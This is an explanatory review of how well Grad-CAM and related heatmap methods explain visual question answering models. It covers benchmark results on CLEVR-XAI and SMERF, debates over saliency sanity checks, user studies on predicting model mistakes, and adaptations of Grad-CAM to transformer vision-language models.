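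A tougher baseline would be a heatmap that spread its mass evenly over all the objects and put none on the background. It would ignore the question, yet it would score about 0.16 on simple questions and 0.32 on complex ones, roughly twice Grad-CAM's scores. Grad-CAM scores lower because about two thirds of its mass lies on the background, a plain grey surface that contains no information about the answer.

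Grad-CAM's heatmaps still contain some information about the question. On simple questions, 0.32 of the mass falls on objects, including 0.09 on the target, so the target gets about 28% of the mass on objects. We would expect about 16% if Grad-CAM ignored the question. The share for LRP is 89%.

### Coarse cells and small objects

The best defence of Grad-CAM is that CLEVR-XAI requires more precision than Grad-CAM's grid can provide. The last convolutional layer of this Relation Network has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers about 334 pixels of the image. A small target covers 189 pixels on average, just over half a cell.

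Each cell also responds to a patch of the image 31 pixels wide, which is wider than the cell itself, so the cells around an object can detect part of it. If Grad-CAM evenly highlighted a three-by-three block of cells with a small object in the middle, a viewer would probably say that the heatmap marked the object, but only about 6% of the heatmap's mass would be on it. A low mass accuracy can therefore mean that the heatmap is blurry rather than wrong.

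Rank accuracy is less sensitive to blur, since a blurry spot centred on the object still has its warmest pixels there. But if the warmest point is off by one cell, rank accuracy can fall to zero, because a cell is about 18 pixels wide and a small target only about 14. This could explain some of the many near-zero scores on simple questions.

To check how much difficult objects affected the results, Arras and colleagues repeated the test on simple questions whose target covered more than 1,000 pixels, or about three cells.

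| Method | Mass accuracy, large targets | Rank accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.55 |

With large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's. Guided Grad-CAM now also does better than Guided Backpropagation, so Grad-CAM adds something useful to the combination. The coarse grid and the small objects explain a large part of Grad-CAM's poor result, but maybe not all of it, since LRP still places many more of its warmest pixels on the object than Grad-CAM does. The researchers did not reduce every method's heatmap to the same 49 cells, which would have made the comparison fairer.

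The defence improves Grad-CAM's reputation more than it helps people read the heatmaps. Relational questions are often about objects close to each other, and CLEVR scenes contain many objects that touch or overlap in the image. If a warm spot covers a sphere and the cube next to it, the viewer can't tell which of them the network used. Larger networks have this problem too. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on image classifiers, traces square blocks in Grad-CAM heatmaps to a grid of 7 by 7 cells that the software enlarges 32 times.

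Excluding blank heatmaps also favours Grad-CAM, and Arras and colleagues do not report how many they excluded. A blank heatmap explains nothing, so they could reasonably have scored each one as zero, which would have made Grad-CAM's scores even lower.

### Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks

These results seem to conflict with a well-known experiment in which Grad-CAM did well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, can produce a convincing "explanation" without using the network.

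"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran two tests on image classifiers. The first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in these comparisons, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned.

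The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed. On CLEVR-XAI the order is almost reversed, with Guided Backpropagation far ahead of Grad-CAM.

The two results are compatible because the sanity checks test only whether a heatmap depends on the network's weights, not whether it highlights the right place. Grad-CAM could hardly fail, since it weights its feature maps by gradients that pass through the layers the test randomises first. A method that always highlighted the wrong object could also pass. Adebayo and colleagues present the checks as a way to rule methods out, not as proof that a method is accurate.

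Grad-CAM passed the test, but that result depends on how the researchers measured the similarity between heatmaps. They used several measures, and on one of them, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

### What do the sanity checks prove?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can decide the result. If a picture contains only one handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. Similar heatmaps from a trained and a random network are then weak evidence about the explanation method.

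Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one task, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation's heatmap for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its heatmaps for a random network and for one not trained on the task covered both photographs. On tasks like this, Guided Backpropagation passes the test of producing different heatmaps for networks that were and weren't trained on the task. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM.

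Their argument fits the CLEVR-XAI results well. Guided Backpropagation put 0.72 of its mass on objects and 0.58 on the target, so about 80% of the mass on objects was on the right one. An edge detector would have traced all the objects, whatever the question. So in a scene with several objects, the output of Guided Backpropagation clearly depends on the question, although the method behaved much like an edge detector on photographs with one main object.

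Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise gets a nearly ideal score when SSIM measures how much a heatmap changes after randomization, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. Noise explains nothing, so the size of the change cannot be used to rank methods. The score also unfairly favors methods with noisy heatmaps, such as the plain gradient.

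They add that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random weights in the later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so the heatmap values there should stay low. A method whose heatmap changes completely may therefore be less faithful than one whose heatmap changes a little.

Several members of this team also developed LRP, which scores poorly on the randomisation test, so they have an interest in the outcome. But that interest does not affect whether the proof about noise is valid, and they found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation agreed better with an occlusion test than the gradient methods did. They did not include Grad-CAM in that comparison. The dispute matters for Grad-CAM mainly because people often cite its passing the randomisation test as evidence that its heatmaps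 can be trusted. Passing shows only that the heatmaps are sensitive to the network. CLEVR-XAI tests more directly whether they highlight the objects that matter.

### SMERF: networks with a known rule

The masks in CLEVR-XAI are based on the assumption that a network that answers correctly uses the objects in the question's program, but the network may have taken a shortcut instead. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that infers a baseball bat from a player and a glove.

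SMERF controls what the network can learn. Its TextBox images are 64 by 64 pixels. Each contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and each of two boxes may be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations. The researchers choose a rule, label the images by it and train a network. They then check its accuracy on each combination, because a shortcut that works for only some combinations would cause errors on the others.

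One rule is "answer 1 only if both boxes are present", so the letter is irrelevant and neither box is enough alone. The trained network was right at least 96.8% of the time on every combination, so its answers must depend on both boxes. This is an interaction, like the product of a pink square and a green circle in the earlier example. The test shows which objects the network's answers depend on, but not how the network combines the boxes internally.

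The researchers trained networks on seven rules. Two rules depend on a single object, either the first box or the letter. The other five depend on several objects. Under one of these, the network has to use the boxes if the first box is present and the letter if it isn't.

### The overlap score and its threshold

One of SMERF's measures is intersection over union, a standard way to score overlap. The researchers blur the heatmap slightly and keep only its warmest pixels, as many as there are in the relevant region $G$. If $T$ is the set of pixels they keep, the score is

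$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T \cup G|}$$

A score of 0.5 or more counts as correct. This threshold comes from work on detecting objects in photographs, and Kim and colleagues consider it lenient for images as simple as these.

The overlap score, like rank accuracy, compares the relevant region with the same number of warmest pixels. If we ignore the blurring, a rank accuracy of $r$ corresponds to an overlap of $r/(2-r)$, so the threshold of 0.5 requires a rank accuracy of two thirds. This lets us roughly convert the CLEVR-XAI results to overlap scores. LRP's average of 0.72 on simple questions corresponds to an overlap of about 0.56, which would pass, and its 0.64 on complex questions corresponds to 0.47, which would narrowly fail. Grad-CAM would fail even on large objects, where its 0.55 corresponds to 0.38.

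The overlap score ignores anything outside the warmest pixels. Suppose the relevant object has a value of 1 at every pixel and an irrelevant object has 0.8. The overlap is perfect because all the warmest pixels are on the relevant object, but a viewer would see two warm objects. The researchers therefore prefer to measure the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on each object, which is mass accuracy under a different name. In their example, the relevant object gets 0.75 and the irrelevant one 0.24.

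### One region and several regions

When the rule depended on one object, most methods averaged above 0.5 on both measures. When it depended on several, every method, including Grad-CAM, fell below 0.5. The researchers plot each method's scores but do not print the numbers, so Grad-CAM's exact averages are not available. They describe its performance on the one-object rules as decent and report a bigger drop on the rules involving several objects.

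Some results were also very poor, which the averages do not show. Under the rule that uses the boxes if the first one is present, 13 of 15 methods did worst on images with the first box and the letter B. The heatmap should have highlighted the box, but most methods highlighted the letter more.

The drop from one object to several also appeared when the researchers used larger networks (AlexNet and VGG16), added noise to the background, or trained the networks to resist small malicious changes to the images. With photographs of baseball stadiums as the background, scores were lower overall and the drop was smaller. So networks are probably easier to explain on the original images, which have black backgrounds, than on real photographs.

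SMERF does not score absent objects, so its results do not cover Grad-CAM's difficulty with "no" answers, which would arise under the "both boxes" rule when a box is missing.

### Different rules, similar heatmaps

The most important SMERF finding for relational questions is that networks with different rules can have nearly the same heatmap. When Kim and colleagues tested such networks on images with several objects, the heatmaps highlighted all the objects to some degree, whichever rule the network followed. Someone with only the heatmaps would have trouble telling a network that needs both boxes from one that uses only the letter.

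The published examples come from Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, a version of LRP, and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the image with a reference image. The researchers write that the other methods behave the same way, but they show no examples from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is unlikely to be an exception, given its low scores on the same rules and its coarser grid. The finding also makes LRP's success on CLEVR-XAI look less complete, because a method can put most of its mass on the relevant objects in one benchmark and still fail to distinguish between rules in another.

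Low scores and similar heatmaps are separate problems. A better method could raise the scores by leaving out irrelevant objects, and the heatmaps for "both boxes" and "only the letter" would then look different. But no such improvement would distinguish "both boxes are present" from "at least one box is present" on an image that contains both, as with the product and the sum.

SMERF's networks classify images and do not receive a question. Each network follows one rule, so studying another rule means training another network. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a heatmap changes properly when the question changes. CLEVR-XAI's main strength is that it can test this. SMERF's rules are also only about which objects are present, not which is closest, furthest or to the left.

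Neither benchmark tests the transformers that most people now use for visual questions. *GridVQA-X*, a framework from 2026, is one of several recent attempts to evaluate explanations for models that combine images and text.

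## Whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers and mistakes

If heatmaps help people understand a VQA model, seeing one alongside the question should make them better at predicting the model's answers and mistakes. Researchers have tested this in several user studies, with mostly disappointing results for heatmaps. Some studies used Grad-CAM and others used the model's own attention maps, so a result for one kind of map may not hold for the other.

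### Predicting a model after 50 examples

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of map on a VQA model that chose among 1,000 answers. They collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers, each of whom did one of two tasks. In failure prediction, the worker saw an image and a question and judged whether the model would answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, the worker named the model's exact answer, right or wrong. The researchers hid the model's answer until the worker had responded, because a worker who saw it could usually check it against the image without knowing anything about the model.

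Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. During practice, some workers got feedback after every guess and others got none. In knowledge prediction the images were random photographs, so a worker might have to predict the model's answer to a question about the colour of an umbrella when the picture had no umbrella in it.

| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
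|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "correct" | 58.29% | – |
| Always guessing the model's commonest answer to the question | – | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 percentage points on the first task and 29.84 on the second. Some workers saw one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's most confident answer, attention maps over the image and the words of the question, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them). None of the three made a significant difference on either task, whether Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice.

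The study collected 28,000 responses, but probably from small groups of people. According to an earlier version, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), two workers answered each question in each condition, which makes 14 people per condition and task. The results with and without feedback are the same in both versions, so the groups probably stayed the same size. Each average would then come from 700 test answers, and two such groups could easily differ by four or five points by chance. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit from Grad-CAM, but probably not one as large as the benefit of feedback.

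### The seven questions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose seven questions, about the kind of animal in the picture, the time, what the people were doing, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of an umbrella. None of them is about how one object relates to another. Counting people involves several regions of the picture but doesn't require comparing them. We therefore can't tell from this study whether heatmaps are less useful for relational questions than for others.

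The questions suggest why practice worked so much better than explanations. With feedback, workers could learn that the model usually answered "no" when asked about rain, that it gave times such as "daytime" instead of clock times, and that it judged the number of people from the general layout of the scene. Most of this concerns which words the model tends to use, but a heatmap shows only places, so a worker who sees warm colours on the sky still has to know which word the model will use for it.

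Feedback on 50 images might also reveal that a network answers questions about a pink square by naming the more common shape in the scene. A heatmap would not reveal this shortcut.

### Do heatmaps contain information that people miss?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. Since even researchers who knew the model well had this trouble, it is not surprising that the maps gave online workers little help.

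The heatmaps may still contain information that helps predict the model's failures. The team also trained small neural networks to predict these failures, and one, given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap, was right 73.14% of the time. It learned from about 81,000 examples, whereas people had at most 50, so it could have picked up patterns too subtle for people to notice.

Another network, which received the question and a summary of the image, reached 65%. The eight-point difference does not measure what a heatmap adds to an image, because the first network did not receive the image summary. The researchers also report no result for a network that received only the question. Such a network might do fairly well if the model answers some questions much more accurately than others.

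People who had practised with feedback averaged 75.75% accuracy without any explanation, slightly more than the network with the heatmaps. The information in the heatmaps may therefore overlap with what people learn from practice. The best predictor received the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers instead of heatmaps, and was right 81% of the time. With only the top five probabilities, accuracy fell to 61.43%, which may be why the confidence bars helped so little.

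### People trust a well-placed map

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues investigated why attention maps had not made people any better at predicting whether the model would be right. The maps they tested came from a transformer's attention, not from Grad-CAM.

Ray and colleagues measured each map's relevance by its rank correlation with a human attention map for the same question. The more relevant the maps were, the more often people expected a correct answer. Relevance was a nearly useless guide, however, because it averaged 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. It would be a good guide if the model's mistakes came from attending to the wrong place.

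In their example, the question is what kind of truck the picture shows. The model attends to the truck but answers "pickup", although it is a dump truck. The heatmap highlights the right object but doesn't show that the model has misidentified it. A model can also fail on a relational question by attending to all the right objects but comparing them wrongly.

### Error maps

To warn people about such cases, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the image, the question, and the VQA model's attention weights and answer scores. They then applied Grad-CAM to the second network's "failure" score to produce an error map, whose warm regions are those that led the network to predict a mistake. In the truck example, the warm regions cover the truck. By viewing the error map with the attention map, a person can see that the model is attending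 to the right object but may still answer incorrectly.

Error maps had a higher average relevance when the model's answer was wrong (0.28) than when it was right (0.209).

In the user study, two groups saw error maps together with an improved attention map. For one group, the attention map came from the part of the transformer whose attention best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the other, it came from a network trained to imitate human attention maps. The table shows how often each group expected a correct answer, calculated from the published accuracies.

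| What people saw | Expected a correct answer when the model was right | Expected a correct answer when the model was wrong | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.02% | 50.69% | 57.18% |
| Standard attention map | 63.16% | 50.44% | 56.87% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 59.53% | 39.58% | 60.00% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 65.21% | 44.94% | 60.13% |

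The maps improved people's overall prediction accuracy by about three points. The largest gain was on the model's mistakes, which people predicted with 60.42% accuracy using the selected attention maps and error maps, up from 49.31% without maps. General pessimism about the model does not fully explain this gain, because the gap between the first two columns grew from about 13 points to 20. The abstract mentions a 30% improvement, but it is unclear how this follows from the results.

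It is hard to say how much of this is due to the error maps, because no group saw only the error maps or only the improved attention maps. An error map also explains the second network, so it is only indirect evidence about the VQA model. Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

They illustrate the difference with a contrived map that shows a blob in the centre of the image when the second network predicts success and random values when it predicts failure. This map scores 14.51 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, compared with 4.93 for the error maps, although it conveys only the predicted outcome and not which regions matter. Giving people the prediction directly might have helped more than the error maps did, since the second network was about 70% accurate and people who saw its error maps were only 60% accurate. The study had no group that received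 only the prediction.

### Explanations that helped when the model was wrong

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) had reported more encouraging results a year earlier. It also used explanations based on attention, not Grad-CAM. Its 90 participants, in six groups of 15, completed 10,513 trials. One group saw no explanations. Four groups each saw one type: an attention map over the image, attention over whole objects, an attention map they could redraw, or a combination of boxes, object relations and text. The sixth group saw all of these. After each prediction, participants learned the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

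When the model was wrong, people with explanations were better at predicting that it would be than people without them (p < 0.0001), but the difference was not significant when the model was right (p = 0.061). The test appears to treat every trial as independent, although each person completed many trials, so the evidence for the first result is probably weaker than its p-value suggests.

Several differences could explain why Alipour and colleagues found a benefit and Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not. Participants in Alipour's study saw many different questions, so they had less chance to learn the model's habits on any one of them, and explanations may have had more to add. The study also left out yes/no and counting questions. Some of its explanations used people's labels for the objects in the images and the relations between them, so they included information that did not come from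 the model.

Participants in this study rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. Explanations helped people spot mistakes on average, but those that people found most helpful were also the most misleading when the model was wrong. This fits the finding that people take a well-placed map as a sign of a right answer.

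### Larger studies of Grad-CAM

The largest user studies of Grad-CAM itself concern image classifiers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of Grad-CAM and three other methods, with 950 participants. In one task, people saw a prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, which has photographs of many kinds of object, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

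In a harder task, Kim and colleagues showed people four possible predictions for one image, each with its own heatmap, and asked them to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the category names so that people could not simply recognise the object. With Grad-CAM, people picked the correct bird 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%, so the heatmaps were almost no help when the classifier was wrong.

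The 2023 paper *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticizes HIVE for requiring people to rate vague ideas numerically, which different people do very differently. The paper is about methods that compare an image with stored examples, and its objection barely applies to a task in which people only pick one of four heatmaps.

In HIVE, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap fell on the object, which seems to contradict Ray and colleagues. The difference may come from what people knew. In VQA, the question tells the viewer which object the heatmap should highlight, whereas HIVE's participants did not know which category a heatmap was for. When Kim and colleagues did reveal the correct category on ImageNet, people became slightly worse at picking the correct prediction. They suggest that the label may have made people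 favour heatmaps that covered the object well, which is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. If so, the two studies may agree, and knowing what to look for can make a heatmap slightly more misleading.

Grad-CAM did better than two other heatmap methods in a recent comparison. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people to estimate how accurately a classifier recognised various categories. The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME, a method that hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Participants also predicted which individual images the classifier would get right, and with Grad-CAM they were wrong 37% of the time. Every participant saw some kind of heatmap, so the study doesn't show whether Grad-CAM is better than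 no heatmap.

### When it helps to know where

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. When the task was to understand or predict the AI, heatmaps were usually more helpful if the AI was wrong, as Alipour and colleagues had found.

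Heatmaps helped people most consistently with finding biases. This makes sense, because a bias often shows up as a location, such as the highlighted faces that revealed the doctor-and-nurse classifier's bias. Heatmaps did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, for which the same parts of the image were relevant. Müller concludes that a heatmap is useful when the task depends on knowing where the relevant features are.

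That is a problem for relational questions, where the viewer also needs to know how the network compared the objects. One study in the review comes close to testing this. People tried to classify images from only the parts that a heatmap method had selected. This was easy when the category depended on a single object, but harder when it depended on relations between objects or on the scene as a whole. The study is only indirect evidence, because it did not involve VQA and nobody had to predict a model's behaviour.

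### Newer models also attend to the right place when they are wrong

The problem Ray and colleagues identified persists in newer models. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) examined four vision-language models on questions about text in photographs. The models attended to the region with the answer about as strongly when they answered incorrectly as when they answered correctly. Often they had found the text but could not read it. Accuracy on the smallest text rose from 39.38% to 69.95% for one of the four, LLaVA-1.5, when it also received an enlarged crop of the right region.

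*Seeing but Not Believing* extends the finding to other kinds of question and attributes some of the errors to the models favouring answers that are likely from text alone. The models answered more accurately when the researchers highlighted the parts of the image that the models were already attending to. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure on altered pictures, such as images of three-legged animals. Qwen2.5-VL attended to the relevant details but still miscounted, apparently because it relied on what it had memorised about such objects.

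All three analyses concern attention maps rather than Grad-CAM, and none tested whether people could predict the models' answers. But if people still expect a right answer whenever a map highlights the right part of the image, these maps will mislead them too.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, the study of scanned documents mentioned earlier, reports a more hopeful result. Participants could reliably tell the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, and they could often recover the correct answer from the heatmap and answer box alone. They could probably do this because the answer is written inside the box, so they could read it and compare it with the question. No single box contains the answer to "Which shape is furthest from the pink square?", so a viewer has to compare the distances without help from the map.

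## Grad-CAM on transformer-based vision-language models

Researchers designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks and have mostly tested it on them, but transformers now answer most visual questions. Using Grad-CAM on a transformer requires choosing what replaces the feature maps and which number to use as the answer score. The few direct tests suggest that the usual choices work poorly.

### Patches and attention

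A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. LLaVA-1.5, an open language model that also accepts images, uses a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 image tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes weights for all the tokens that token can draw on, then adds a weighted average of their contents to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

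Information in a convolutional network spreads gradually from a cell to its neighbours, whereas a patch in a transformer can take in information from across the image in a single layer. The token for a patch of empty floor may therefore contain information about a pink square elsewhere. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, give this as a reason why activity late in a transformer may not line up with the objects. They add that vision transformers often use background patches to gather and process information from the rest of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background could therefore be faithful to the model, which would be much harder to argue for a convolutional network.

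How the question affects a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the model. In LLaVA-1.5, the image and the words form one sequence, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. If the image comes first, the image features don't depend on the question, so the question affects the heatmap only through the gradients, as in the classic VQA network. In LXMERT, an older transformer for VQA, the image tokens also attend to the words, so both the features and the gradients depend on the question.

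### Weighting patch features by their gradients

The most direct way to adapt Grad-CAM to a transformer is to put the patch tokens back on their grid. If each token has 1,024 numbers, the first number from every token forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on. The original formulas then apply unchanged.

Many vision transformers compute their final output from one extra token that belongs to no patch, and a language model computes its next word from the last token in the sequence. After the last attention layer, the image tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are all zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use image features from before that point. Published descriptions are often vague about where the features are taken from. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, takes them "from the last layer of the language model's decoder", which can only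 work if it means the features that go into the layer.

According to *Seeing but Not Believing*, the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, and only deeper layers, roughly the 16th to the 26th, concentrate on the region with the evidence. Heatmaps for the same answer can therefore look very different at layer 5 and layer 20.

### Weighting attention by its gradients

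The other common adaptation uses the attention weights instead of the features. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, applied Grad-CAM to the heads of the last attention layer. Let $A^h_j$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to image token $j$ when it updates the token that produces the answer. Each head's weights form a map over the image, and Grad-CAM treats this map like a feature map:

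$$L_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_h A^h_j\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_h$ is the average gradient of the answer score with respect to the weights of head $h$. Chefer and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method, which multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, removes negative results and only then averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_j}\,A^h_j\Big)$$

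This is the same difference as between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, so Chefer and colleagues' method can distinguish two similar objects that Grad-CAM would mark equally.

Their method also follows information through all the layers. Each token starts out relevant only to itself, and every layer then adds relevance in proportion to $\bar{A}$. For example, suppose the token for a circle takes in information from the token for the pink square in the first layer, with a strength of 0.5. In the second layer, the answer token takes in information only from the circle's token, with a strength of 1. A map of the last layer would show only the circle, while the combined map gives the circle a relevance of 1 and the pink square a relevance of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For relational questions, a map of one late layer can therefore leave out the object of interest even though the model used it.

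### Which word to explain

The classic VQA network has one score for the answer "circle", but a model that writes "The shape furthest from the pink square is a circle" computes a new set of scores for every word. *SurgXBench* applies Grad-CAM to the score of one chosen word. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), a study of false statements by multimodal models, applies it to the sum of the output scores. It also repeats the calculation on noisy copies of the image and averages the heatmaps.

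The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so before the ReLU, a heatmap for the whole sentence is the sum of the heatmaps for its words. In the example, the words "pink square" only repeat the question, but they may well raise the heatmap's values over the pink square. A viewer could then conclude that the model measured the distance from the pink square when it had only mentioned the square. A heatmap for the word "circle" alone avoids this, but the model writes that word after the rest of the sentence and may be relying on its own text.

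*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) also evaluates explanations on only the words whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. This removes words such as "the" and "is", but might keep "pink" and "square".

### Deleting image regions from LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues tested the attention version of Grad-CAM on LXMERT, using 10,000 random questions from the validation set of a standard VQA dataset. LXMERT's image tokens are 36 regions supplied by an object detector, rather than patches. The researchers ranked the regions by importance and recorded accuracy as they removed them step by step.

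They did this twice for each explanation method, once removing the most important regions first and once removing the least important first. With a good ranking, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and stay high for a long time in the second. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the whole process. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the difference between the two scores and would be about zero for a random ranking.

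| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 51.10 | 63.24 | 12.14 |
| Their earlier method, based on LRP | 52.75 | 61.46 | 8.71 |
| LRP on the last layer's heads | 52.82 | 60.90 | 8.08 |
| Last layer's attention, no gradients | 54.17 | 61.34 | 7.17 |
| Attention combined over layers, no gradients | 57.23 | 58.64 | 1.41 |
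| Grad-CAM on the last layer's heads | 59.21 | 60.08 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM's ranking of the regions was barely better than random. Using only the last layer cannot fully explain this, since that layer's plain attention weights did much better. Weighting the heads by their average gradients seems to have made the map worse. The ReLU may have contributed, because attention weights are never negative, so many regions end up tied at zero if most heads get a negative $\alpha_h$.

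Grad-CAM was a little better at ranking the words of the question, with a difference of 3.85 points, but the difference for Chefer and colleagues' method was 27.09. On a transformer that classifies photographs, the difference was 7.46 for Grad-CAM and 37.29 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

Even with every image region removed, LXMERT still answered some questions correctly from the wording, which reduces the differences for all the methods. Chefer and colleagues did not report results for relational questions separately, and deletion tests are limited for these questions in particular. If removing either the pink square or the circle changes the answer, both regions matter, but the test doesn't show whether the model compared their positions.

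*Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) repeats this kind of test on LXMERT and finds that its own newer method does about as well as the one by Chefer and colleagues.

### Deletion tests on newer models

*AnswerMap* (2026) tests the method by Chefer and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent open model. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, painted the eight most important grey, and counted how many correct answers changed. They used 800 questions from GQA, a dataset of compositional questions about photographs, and 400 questions about text in photographs.

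| Cells painted grey | Changed answers, GQA | Changed answers, text in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 22.4% | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 18.2% | 48.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 36.8% |
| Random cells | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 3.0% | 18.8% |

Gradients clearly helped in this study, although it did not include Grad-CAM. On GQA, attention alone did no better than random cells, even though the researchers had picked the best layer in advance on another task.

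AnswerMap, the new method, divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one row or column at a time, and asks whether the thing in question is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This works poorly for relations. If the pink square is at the top left and the circle is at the bottom right, the model answers "yes" for both rows and both columns, so the empty cells at the top right and bottom left also get high values.

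Gong and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and other explanation methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 captioned photographs. They measured the model's confidence in its original output on a scale from 0 (blank image) to 100 (full image). After they removed the 30% of pixels each method ranked most important, confidence was still 78.34 for Grad-CAM, compared with 73.50 for plain attention and 50.34 for their own method. Grad-CAM did better than plain attention when they added the top 30% to a blank image, reaching 28.02 compared with 15.95. Without a score for random pixels, it is hard to know how much information Grad-CAM's heatmaps contain. The results for CAM and Grad-CAM are identical to the last digit, which may mean the researchers applied Grad-CAM in a way that reduces it to CAM.

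*GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces another explanation method for these models, reports a very similar deletion score for Grad-CAM, 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* reports that LLaVA-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM and made for LLaVA models, often misses key regions.

### What Grad-CAM showed about CLIP

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. It turns each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. Many multimodal language models use CLIP's image encoder, so if CLIP mixes up which colour belongs to which object, those models may make the same mistake.

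Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used Grad-CAM on patch features to look for such mix-ups. They gave CLIP two images with two captions each. The first image contained coloured shapes, including a green circle and a red square. For "a green circle", the heatmap highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which was not in the image, the highlighting was split between the red square and the green circle. The second image was a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot. For "a dog", the heatmap concentrated on the dog's snout, face and paws, but for "a dog behind a pot", it was scattered over the dog, the pot and the background.

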